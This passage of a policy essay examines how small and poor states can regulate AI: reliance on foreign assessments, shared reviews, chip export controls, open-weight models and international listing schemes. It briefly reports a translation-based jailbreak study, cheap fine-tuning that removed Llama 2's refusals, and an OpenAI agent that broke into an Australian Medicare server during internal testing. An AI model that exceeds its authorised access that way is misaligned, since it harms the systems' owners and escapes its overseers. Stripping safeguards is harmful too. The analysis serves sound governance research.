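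Regulators must also be sure that the product they approve is the one the other agency tested. In the drug survey, 44% of companies complained that regulators interpret this requirement too strictly. With AI, strictness would be reasonable, because a provider can change a model overnight and each customer may adjust it. The law would have to require providers to state which version they sell and report changes to it. It would also need a simple clause allowing the regulator to use foreign assessments. In the survey, 41% of companies said some countries lack such a clause for medicines.

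### Where a foreign test stops being valid

A drug that works in Germany usually works in Zimbabwe, but there are exceptions. For example, some malaria medicines destroy red blood cells in people with an inherited enzyme deficiency that is common in parts of Africa. Such exceptions are much more common with AI systems, because their results depend on language, local data and how people use them.

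In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University used Google Translate to put harmful requests into other languages and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It gave harmful help with fewer than 1% of the requests in English but 53% in Zulu. A South African regulator could not have learned of this gap from an English test. Developers have made improvements since, and current models may do much better. In the American test before the 2026 midterms, chatbots failed to answer voters' questions more than twice as often in Spanish as in English. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) calls for benchmarks in more than 25 African languages.

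Differences in local data can be an even larger problem. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* gives the example of credit scoring that quietly excludes informal workers. Suppose a tool wrongly refuses 5% of reliable borrowers who have payslips and 40% of those who do not (invented figures). It would wrongly refuse 6.8% of all reliable borrowers in a country where 5% of them lack payslips, and 29.5% in a country where 70% do. A test in the first country would be accurate but would mislead a regulator in the second who relied on the overall rate.

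An assessment done elsewhere may also be less useful where the software is used differently. A hospital in Munich may have a radiologist check every scan that the software marks as normal, while a rural clinic buys the same software because it has no radiologist. An assessment that assumes human oversight is of little use for judging the software in the clinic.

A regulator can therefore rely on the foreign work for security, documentation and general performance, and spend its time on these local questions. Medicines regulators do something similar, and *Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance* recommends that they put the time saved into tasks such as monitoring medicines already on sale.

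### Sharing files with neighbours

The five-officer authority had 2,000 spare hours a year, enough to read 50 files at 40 hours each. Suppose it joins a scheme like ZAZIBONA in which two countries read each file in full and every country spends five more hours on local checks.

| Arrangement | Hours per file for each country | Files covered a year |
|---|---|---|
| One country alone | 40 | 50 |
| Two countries sharing | 45 | 44 |
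| Four countries sharing | 25 | 80 |
| Nine countries sharing | 13.9 | 144 |
| Accepting a foreign assessment | 5 | 400 |

Two countries sharing the work would be worse off than if each worked alone, because both would read every file. With nine countries, the number of active members ZAZIBONA had when researchers surveyed them, each would cover nearly three times as many files as it would alone. But they would gain only if the same products were on sale in all nine. The gain would be large for a global hiring platform and zero for a tool that one local bank built for itself.

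Joint enforcement could also give small countries more leverage. In the earlier invented example, a $32.8 million fine equalled more than 16 years of Meta's profit from a country with two million users. If ten such countries jointly imposed a single fine of that size, and Meta had to leave all of them to escape it, the fine would equal less than two years of its profit there, and a threat to leave would be harder to believe.

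African data protection authorities already have a network, though it cannot issue fines. Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (May & June)* reports that the network adopted the Abidjan Declaration and a roadmap for 2026–2030 at its 2026 annual meeting. The meeting covered AI, cross-border data transfers and harmonising rules, and the network admitted Malawi, Guinea, Togo and Madagascar. Nigeria's commission also signed cooperation agreements there with its counterparts in Morocco and Gambia. The network depends on national authorities, which governments can abolish. In the same two months, Niger's government approved a decree dissolving its data protection authority and handing the work to two ministries.

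A joint body with its own staff would be sturdier but takes much longer to build. The African Union adopted a treaty for an African Medicines Agency in 2019, but the agency didn't get its first director-general until 2025. An AI equivalent started now might not open until several generations of models later. Joint reviews between existing offices could begin much sooner, since ZAZIBONA started with four agencies and a memorandum.

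### Using the regulators a country already has

The Cayman Islands has 89,000 people and no AI regulator. Deasey-Weinstein, who leads the AI work of the islands' digital strategy, writes in *When the framework doesn't fit* that a separate AI regulator would be illogical at that size. The plan is to give AI oversight to the financial regulator, which already uses risk-based rules, and the ombudsman, which already deals with cross-border compliance. The Caymans are a rich financial centre, so this does not show that Niger could do the same. But most poor countries have a central bank, which is often among their better-staffed institutions.

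This could work for credit scoring in Kenya. The central bank began licensing digital lenders in 2022, after complaints that loan apps harassed borrowers and their contacts. It could make discrimination tests a condition of the licence without waiting for an AI law. But the bank was slow, and by June 2025 it had licensed 126 of roughly 700 applicants. Tech Hive Advisory also reports that Kenya's High Court suspended an AI-assisted service that reads medical scans remotely, over alleged breaches of existing health and data protection laws.

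Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, argue that countries without AI developers can enforce their rules against the local companies that use AI. They expect these companies to be numerous and to compete with one another, so those that obey the rules will want the regulator to pursue those that don't. They recommend that such countries try to influence the developers by forming coalitions in the international bodies that write technical standards, where each national body usually has one vote.

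Small states may lack the competition that this argument assumes. Shareef, a former technology minister in the Maldives, writes in *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels* that a small state buying a digital identity system may have two credible suppliers, not 20. The contract is tiny for a global supplier, so the state cannot insist on much. Its one vote on a standard also helps less than it seems, because most of the influence lies in drafting the standard, and companies can afford to send experts to meetings for years. Shareef proposes that small island states bargain together through groups such as the Caribbean Community and the Pacific Islands Forum.

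### Who pays for the help

Outside help can come from the companies that the rules are supposed to control. Nigeria launched its AI strategy in April 2025. According to Just Security's *Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No*, the strategy cites a Google report as a guide. That report recommends "100% adoption of cloud-first policies", meaning that organisations should rent computing from cloud companies before considering their own servers. Google, which sells cloud services, also helped create the workshop behind the strategy, together with Meta and Microsoft.

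Chowdhury and Das write that Google committed US$2.1 million to developing Nigeria's AI strategy, but the Just Security article they cite describes the money as support for carrying the strategy out. Oluka (2025) reported the commitment on 28 November, seven months after the strategy's launch, so the money is unlikely to have paid for the drafting. In *Partnering for Nigeria's AI-powered future*, Balogun, Google's director for West Africa, writes that it goes to local organisations that teach AI skills and online safety, and to one that will help public institutions with cybersecurity.

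The recommendation on cloud services was in the strategy before any of this money arrived, but the conflict of interest remains, because a ministry that hopes for the next grant has a reason to avoid offending the company. Techpoint Africa's *Nigeria gets 2.8 billion Google grant to advance AI* describes another scheme, in which the ministry and Google chose ten start-ups for funding and Google Cloud credits. One of them, Lendsqr, makes software for lenders, so it could fall under a future high-risk rule.

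Despite company influence, draft policies in Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya name dependence on American technology companies as a threat to security and sovereignty, iAfrica reports. Larger states are also subject to this influence. According to Pan African Review, lobbying by OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Google weakened Brazil's AI bill, which dropped content-recommendation algorithms from its high-risk list.

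Foreign aid agencies and foundations have a different kind of influence, since AI rules do not usually bind them. Just Security notes that Germany's development agency and the World Economic Forum worked on Rwanda's policy. UNESCO helped with Zimbabwe's strategy, using money from an American foundation, and the strategy had no budget of its own. The risk is that a strategy reflects what funders like to support and that the work stops when they leave. ZAZIBONA also took money from the British government, the Gates Foundation and the World Bank, but its members pay for the meetings they host. The heads of the member agencies insisted on this from the start so that the scheme could survive without donors.

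A fee set by law is a better way to collect money from companies. A drug company that applies through ZAZIBONA pays each regulator a fee, but it does not choose the reviewers and cannot withdraw the payment if it dislikes the result. Gujarat's reformed audits worked on the same principle. An AI regulator could charge every provider of a high-risk system and put the fees into a fund it controls. Small markets would raise little this way, which is another reason to share the work.

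### Depending on someone else's judgement

Critics of reliance doubt that a regulator with hardly any staff freely chooses to rely on others. *Trust Beyond Borders* points out that WHO's principles let each regulator decide how far to do so, but that scarce resources push poorer regulators towards a few trusted agencies in rich countries. *Improving the efficiency of the regulatory approvals of HIV in vitro diagnostics* quotes WHO's reply that reliance does not weaken oversight or compromise independence. That is true of a regulator able to disagree with the agencies it relies on, but one without a statistician lacks the expertise to do so, whatever its legal powers.

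The foreign regulator can also change its plans. When the EU postponed its high-risk rules by 16 months, any country that planned to use European assessments of hiring software had to wait too, though it had no vote on the delay. Deasey-Weinstein cites a UN finding that 118 countries took no part in any of seven major international initiatives on AI governance. Rules that others write tend to depend on offices and budgets that most of those countries lack.

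Joint schemes reduce this dependence because members do some of the assessing themselves. ZAZIBONA held 16 training sessions in its first six years, and its member countries take turns writing reviews. A country that only accepts foreign assessments could keep some judgement of its own by testing a random tenth of the approved systems on local data and in local languages. For the five-officer authority that handles 400 files a year, that would mean 40 tests. A full product test takes 200 hours, so 40 of them would take four times the hours it has to spare. It would have to limit each test to one question, such as how often the tool refuses people without payslips. The results would be worth sending to the regulator that did the original assessment, since the same faults may affect informal workers in its own country.

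## What weak and disputed enforcement means for frontier AI

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of them, and people use them almost everywhere. A country that fails to enforce its rules on credit scoring mostly harms its own borrowers, but failing to enforce a rule on frontier models may also harm people in other countries, depending on where the rule has to be enforced.

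### Training, chips and use

A rule on training binds the developer before anyone uses the model. It might require tests of whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. Only the states where developers work have to enforce it, so Niger's lack of AI inspectors does not weaken a California company's duty to test its models. The rule fails if one of those few states does not enforce it, or if a developer can move to a country that has no such rule.

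Rules on computing power involve more states. A chip designed in California may be made in Taiwan, installed in a server in Malaysia and used in a data centre in the Gulf, and customs officers in any of these places can let it be diverted. Rules on use involve every state, because anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot to commit fraud.

| Where the rule applies | Who has to enforce it | Effect of weak enforcement in one other country |
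|---|---|---|
| Training | The few states where developers work | Little, unless a developer can move there |
| Chips and data centres | Chip-making states and every country the chips pass through | Some chips leak |
| Use | Every state | Harm to its own residents, and to foreigners if offenders work from there |

How much a gap in enforcement matters also depends on the aim of the rule. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described an island where each resident builds a stretch of the sea wall, and the lowest stretch determines whether everyone floods. A ban on releasing a model that can design a pandemic virus works like that wall, since a single release defeats its purpose. A rule meant to slow a rival country's AI programme can work even if enforcement is partial, because each shipment that customs officers stop leaves the rival with fewer chips.

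### What states without a frontier developer have written

Most governments can regulate only the use of frontier AI and parts of its supply chain. In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues published a study of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. They read 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, and sorted 382 provisions on general-purpose AI into risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting.

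| What they counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Provisions in binding law | 85 of 382 (22%) |
| Evaluation provisions in binding law | 6 of 136 |
| Evaluation provisions that allow self-assessment | 90 of 136 |
| Bans that do not mention who would notice a breach | About 71 of 127 |
| Public bodies that are dedicated AI regulators | 9 of 144 |

The EU and Brazil account for more than half of the binding provisions, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none. Only the EU and South Korea legally require companies to evaluate the models they build, and their rules cover different models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must also meet two other conditions.

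Five of the nine dedicated regulators have no enforcement powers. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests frontier models that companies choose to submit, but it could not order a company to fix a model if testing revealed a dangerous ability. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

The 22% figure probably understates the pressure on local companies. A Japanese expert told the researchers that Japanese companies treat ministry guidance as an order. A bank in the United Arab Emirates could lose its licence for ignoring the central bank's guidance on AI. But this pressure works on companies that already answer to the ministry or the central bank, and most developers of frontier models do not. The study also records what the texts require, not whether anyone obeys them. Its framework draws partly on the EU's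 AI Act, so the EU was bound to score well.

### Should these states regulate only use?

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that governments outside the United States and China should give up trying to steer how companies develop frontier models. His main example is the EU's AI Act. He concedes that its code of practice is an effective tool on paper, but he expects any developer that finds a duty too burdensome to get the American government to intervene. He thinks such laws worked best when few politicians were watching, as with early data protection law, whereas AI now draws wide attention. He also argues that campaigners lose influence at home when they ask a government to spend its bargaining power on a global cause.

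Leicht recommends that these governments defend their people against misuse, prepare for lost jobs and incomes, and invest in defensive technology. Leicht and Ball (2026) make the economic half of the case in *The Race Worth Winning*, arguing that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

Schwab and colleagues reply that these states have largely taken this advice already. Of the 127 bans in their sample, 90 concern how people use a model and only 24 concern what it can do. They see this as deliberate rather than a failed attempt to copy the EU. But they also think governments could do more without waiting for a treaty, by attaching consequences to the tests their institutes already run.

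That second suggestion seems right, and it need not bring the confrontation Leicht fears. A British law could stop hospitals and ministries from buying a model until its developer had fixed a fault the institute found. Washington would find it harder to call this an attack on an American company than if Britain had imposed a fine, because the government would be refusing to buy something. A government that buys little software would have much less leverage.

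Events have only partly tested Leicht's prediction. The AI Office has gained its powers and has started asking developers questions, but his prediction concerns an order that costs a developer real money or delays a release, and the office does not appear to have issued one yet.

### Ninety-two days in Australia

The distinction between development and use does not hold when a model causes harm abroad before its developer has released it. Around 4 a.m. Australian time on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

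OpenAI was testing the agent internally without the usual safeguards and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency. It then got the Medicare server to carry out its instructions, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
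|---|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI's record until its email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Email until the prime minister's office knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

The email went to an address where members of the public report security holes. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened it almost 36 hours later and took until 15 September to confirm the problem. The prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), admitting that it should have handled its response better.

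Australia has a rich government and a security centre that works around the clock, yet it still learned of the breach from the company responsible. The government was also slow after it was told, but its nine days made up only a tenth of the total delay. A poorer country might have had nobody to read the company's report.

No one in Australia had bought or deployed the agent, so a law covering only the use of AI would not have applied to OpenAI's conduct. Leicht could fairly answer that better website security would have prevented the breach regardless of the law, and that Australia can secure its websites without anyone's permission. But a government cannot find every security flaw in its systems before an agent does, so it also needs the developer to notice and report breaches.

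Schwab and colleagues found that, outside the EU, no jurisdiction in their sample, which includes Australia, legally requires developers to report serious AI incidents. A 15-day deadline like the EU's, counted from 12 August, would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. It would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs, so a duty to monitor agents while they run would probably have saved more time.

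The reporting duty might not have applied, since nobody appears to have been hurt. None of the twenty jurisdictions has a binding duty to report near misses. The Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and a reporting rule that covers unauthorised access, whether or not it causes damage, would close this gap in the law. Enforcing it could still be difficult because OpenAI is based in California, though the risk of losing Australian customers may give the company a reason to comply.

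### Chips that go missing

Export controls on chips are the largest test so far of whether states can police the supply of computing power. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the highest-performance chips and has refused licences for China by default, with some exceptions. The controls are meant to limit China's AI programme rather than make AI safer, but a safety rule based on computing power would depend on the same exporters, customs officers and inspectors.

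Smuggling estimates are usually given in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and news investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The difference between the two estimates does not measure growth, because Epoch AI's is cumulative and CNAS's covers only one year.

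ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives China a higher total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which includes chips that Chinese companies rent remotely in other countries. Epoch AI's median would be 24% of that total instead of a third. Renting a chip abroad can be legal where importing it is not, so part of China's supply never has to go through customs.

Two American prosecutions in March 2026 suggest how the smuggling works. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two colleagues over servers worth $2.5 billion. Prosecutors allege the three sent the servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, forged documents and showed auditors dummy equipment. In the other case, three people allegedly signed false statements that 750 servers, worth $170 million, were not going to China.

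If the allegation about the dummies is true, the audits failed in much the same way as those in Gujarat, where plants passed because the auditors did not take proper measurements. Counting servers does not reveal which ones are dummies. Inspectors could detect them by testing a random sample of servers with a calculation that only the real chips could finish in time, but somebody has to travel to the site to do it. In 2025 the American bureau that enforces the controls had only about a dozen officers stationed abroad, and one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

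Countries on the smuggling route can act under their own laws. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about the final user of servers that had gone to Malaysia. Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips that July. Both countries have functioning customs services. A smuggler could choose a country without one, but the servers are heavy and expensive, and the smuggler would need a plausible buyer. A sudden order for thousands of servers from a country with no large data centres would look odd to any supplier that cared where they went.

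Much of the weakness lies in Washington. Unnamed insiders allege that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies impeded inquiries into the smuggling of Nvidia chips, and that investigators turned to the FBI instead, according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*. The Commerce Department has also tightened the rules, issuing one in November 2026 to close a loophole, Dille (2026) reported in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), which draws on Chinese procurement contracts up to January 2026, lists gaps that Malaysian officials could not fix, including the lack of a permanent American law behind the controls.

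The controls have still had an effect. ChinaTalk's total for China is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers have supplied worldwide. A leaky rule is much better than none for limiting China's total, but it would be a poor way to prevent one dangerous training run. Meta trained Llama 3.1, its largest model of 2024, on about 16,000 H100s, using nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. The 300,000 smuggled chips that investigators have traced would be enough for 18 clusters of that size.

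### Copies that nobody can recall

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they can run it without the developer, so a rule on the developer cannot recall those copies. A regulator could at most order the developer to delete its own copy, withdraw the licence and ask websites to take the file down. Law-abiding users might then delete their copies, but the regulator was worried about people who break the law.

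Safeguards inside the model file give limited protection. In 2023 researchers at Palisade Research, an American non-profit, used further training to stop a version of Meta's Llama 2 from refusing harmful requests, for less than $200. The model kept its other abilities. Removing dangerous material from the data before training seems to give longer-lasting protection. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute did this for information related to biological weapons, and their model withstood long attempts to teach it the material again. It could still use such information when a user pasted it into the conversation, so a person who already had the right documents would get some help.

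For open-weight models, the useful rules apply before release, and only the developer's home state can enforce them. Protection is therefore only as strong as the rules in the most permissive state with a capable developer. The strongest open-weight models now come from China, so a testing duty that bound only American and European companies would not cover them.

At the end of 2026, these models are also still only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in late 2025. The lag gives governments some warning, since when an ability appears in a closed model, a downloadable model will probably have it within a year. A bank could use that time to repair its software, but few regulators could write and enforce a rule that quickly.

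Weak states also have the most to lose from a ban on open weights. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, argues that adapting open models to national languages, laws and health systems gives poor countries most of the benefit of AI at a fraction of the cost of training their own. A ban would make them dependent on companies that can raise prices, leave or switch the service off. Requiring developers to test models before release would harm these countries far less, perhaps delaying their access by a few weeks.

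### Moving the data centre

A developer that disliked the rules at home could in theory train its models in a country without any, but the most lawless places are poorly suited to this because they have too little electricity. Companies are now building AI data centres that draw a gigawatt or more, and all the electricity that Abkhazia uses would not power a third of one.

The site would also need chips. A gigawatt would power several hundred thousand H100s in current servers, roughly as many as Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought to China in total up to 2025. Chips also break, and while training Llama 3.1, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. Without spare parts, software updates and engineers from the manufacturer, an operator's cluster would shrink from the first week.

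War is another deterrent, since an investor with $30 billion to spend is unlikely to choose a site whose ownership two armies dispute. Stauffacher describes strikes on large data centres in the Gulf during hostilities in June 2026, on the grounds that the centres supported one side's military. The outages spread to banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict.

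A recognised state with cheap electricity, money and loose rules is a much more plausible destination. It would have to import its chips legally, which gives the exporting government some leverage. An American export licence could require the data centre to admit inspectors and report large training runs, and the exporter could stop deliveries and support if the operator refused. Washington would be enforcing a safety rule in a country that had no such rule of its own. It would also have great power over that country's economy, and might well use the licence for trade or foreign policy aims instead.

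Running a finished model takes far less equipment than training one, so the main risk from disputed territory is misuse of existing models, and a ban on unlicensed training there would accomplish almost nothing.

### A narrow core of binding rules

Stauffacher proposes a treaty that would cover only two dangers: people losing control of the most advanced AI systems, and the use of those systems for biological, cyber or military harm. Governments would cooperate voluntarily on testing methods and incident reports, and would remain free to decide everything else. He models this on the response to the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed on extra capital, closer supervision and plans for orderly failure for the few banks whose collapse could endanger the world's financial system, and left other banks to national rules.

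A narrow treaty suits weak states because it requires little of them. Only 29 banks are on the current list of global systemically important banks, and their home countries do most of the supervision. A treaty on frontier training would similarly bind perhaps a dozen companies, and Bangladesh could join without hiring any inspectors.

The banking precedent supports something weaker than a binding treaty, though. The Basel Committee, which wrote the standards, has no legal authority, so each country has to put them into its own law. Countries have done so at different speeds and with exceptions for their own banks. The extra rules also did not save Credit Suisse, which was on the list. When it failed in 2023, the Swiss authorities set aside its resolution plan and arranged for UBS to buy it.

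Deciding which models to cover is also hard. Stauffacher suggests a threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ training calculations, together with abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. He wants regular reviews, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing. If the computing needed fell to a sixth each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years, below even the EU's threshold. A treaty that took five years to negotiate would have to rely mostly on tests of what models can do, and governments have not yet agreed on those tests.

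Stauffacher thinks poor countries will not sign an agreement without getting something in return, such as shared computing centres and help in adapting open models. He compares this to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised peaceful technology to states that gave up weapons, and he admits that many poorer states feel cheated by that bargain. He also wants open models to be a public good while applying the same obligations to them. This leaves a tension unresolved, because a model that nobody can recall would need stricter tests before release than one its developer can switch off.

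Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI. Such a body could give small countries information they can't get themselves, as Australia's 92 days suggest. How much it learned would depend on its access. The International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites during the 1980s, but discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had been enriching uranium at sites it had not declared. The agency later got wider inspection rights in states that agreed to them, but North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2009.

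An AI monitor would face a similar problem with models that companies keep for internal use, such as the agent that broke into the Medicare website. But even without the power to punish, it could be useful if it could receive incident reports and had to pass them to the affected country within a day. With such a monitor, OpenAI's email would have gone to a duty officer instead of a public inbox.

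### Inspecting ships in port

Shipping has dealt with weak enforcement for decades. Under international conventions, the country whose flag a ship flies must ensure it is safe, but many owners register their ships in countries that charge low fees and inspect little. In 1982, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed in Paris to inspect foreign ships in their own ports, share the results and detain dangerous ships until the owners had repaired them. Other regions later copied the arrangement. Inspectors treat ships from states that have not joined a convention no more leniently than others.

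Port inspection works because the ship has come to port, which is also why Turkey could try the officer of the Lotus. Inspection does not depend on the flag state's consent or competence. Inspectors also publish a list of flags by detention record and visit ships under flags with poor records more often, so a carelessly run registry gradually becomes less attractive to shipowners.

The share of inspections in the Paris group's ports that ended in detention fell from nearly one in ten around 2000 to about one in 25 in recent years, though the two rates are not strictly comparable because the way inspectors choose ships changed in between. Using Swedish inspections from 1996 to 2001, Pierre Cariou and colleagues found that ships had about 63% fewer faults at their next inspection. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, since a ship inspected at its worst tends to look better later, but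 the threat of detention very likely had some effect.

Enforcement can harm people who did nothing wrong. In July 2017 the Egyptian authorities detained the cargo ship Aman because its safety certificates had expired. The owner did not pay to have it released, and a court made the chief officer, a Syrian named Mohammed Aisha, the ship's legal guardian. He could not leave Egypt until April 2021. When a country's ship registry is blacklisted, the country loses fees, but shipowners can switch to another flag within days.

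For AI, the equivalent of a port is any point where a developer needs permission, such as a cloud host, an app store or a government contract. A group of countries could agree that a model needs a valid test report before any of their hosts or public bodies may use it. One member would check each report and the rest would accept the result. Small countries would gain leverage that none has alone, and a developer from a state without any AI law would face the same requirement as one from California.

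Port inspection reaches only ships that want to enter. The owners of the old tankers that carry sanctioned Russian oil avoid strict ports and switch between countries willing to register their ships. AI companies and users can avoid similar checks. Clearview AI stayed away from Europe, and people can run downloaded open-weight models without a hosting company. Such checks would therefore work well against careless commercial developers but badly against criminals.

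### Putting countries on a list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It has no power to fine anyone. It has every country's system assessed and puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" until they carry out an agreed plan. For countries on a much shorter "black list", it asks members to apply extra checks or sanctions. Banks around the world enforce the standards by charging more to deal with listed countries or by avoiding them.

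The political scientist Julia Morse found that countries listed by the FATF brought their laws on terrorist financing up to standard faster than others. By the FATF's own count, the share of assessed countries whose laws were satisfactory rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% ten years later. The FATF also found that most countries were much worse at applying those laws. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock would predict this gap when outsiders reward governments more readily for passing laws than for enforcing them.

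In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, the economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the flow of foreign capital into a country by 7.6% of its annual output on average, or about US$1.5 billion for an economy of US$20 billion. The figure is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the listing, and countries often get listed when other things are going wrong. But even a third of that loss would far exceed any AI regulator's budget. Some governments have also used the FATF's standards as a pretext for restricting charities and critics. In 2024 the FATF decided that it would normally give the poorest countries a lower priority for listing and more time to improve.

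A list for AI would be harmful if it only graded national AI laws. Most poor countries have no frontier developer or large data centre, so listing them would reduce investment there without making any model safer. It might also push them to pass laws they could not enforce. A defensible list would name only states that allow frontier models to be trained in large data centres without supervision. Chip makers and cloud companies would then apply extra checks to buyers there, as banks do for customers in listed countries. The main difficulty is that the most likely candidates are powerful. The United States and China would have a large say in any such list, and neither would agree to appear on it.

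Listing a country does little if its government cannot control its territory. The FATF moved Myanmar to its black list in October 2022, but Shwe Kokko kept growing for years because the militia chief who guarded it did not have to explain the listing to foreign banks. Listing works better where a government lacks only recognition. Taiwan belongs to the FATF's Asia-Pacific affiliate under the name Chinese Taipei and goes through the same assessments as its neighbours. Northern Cyprus has no such seat, and assessors who visit the Republic of Cyprus can judge only the part of the island that the Republic controls.
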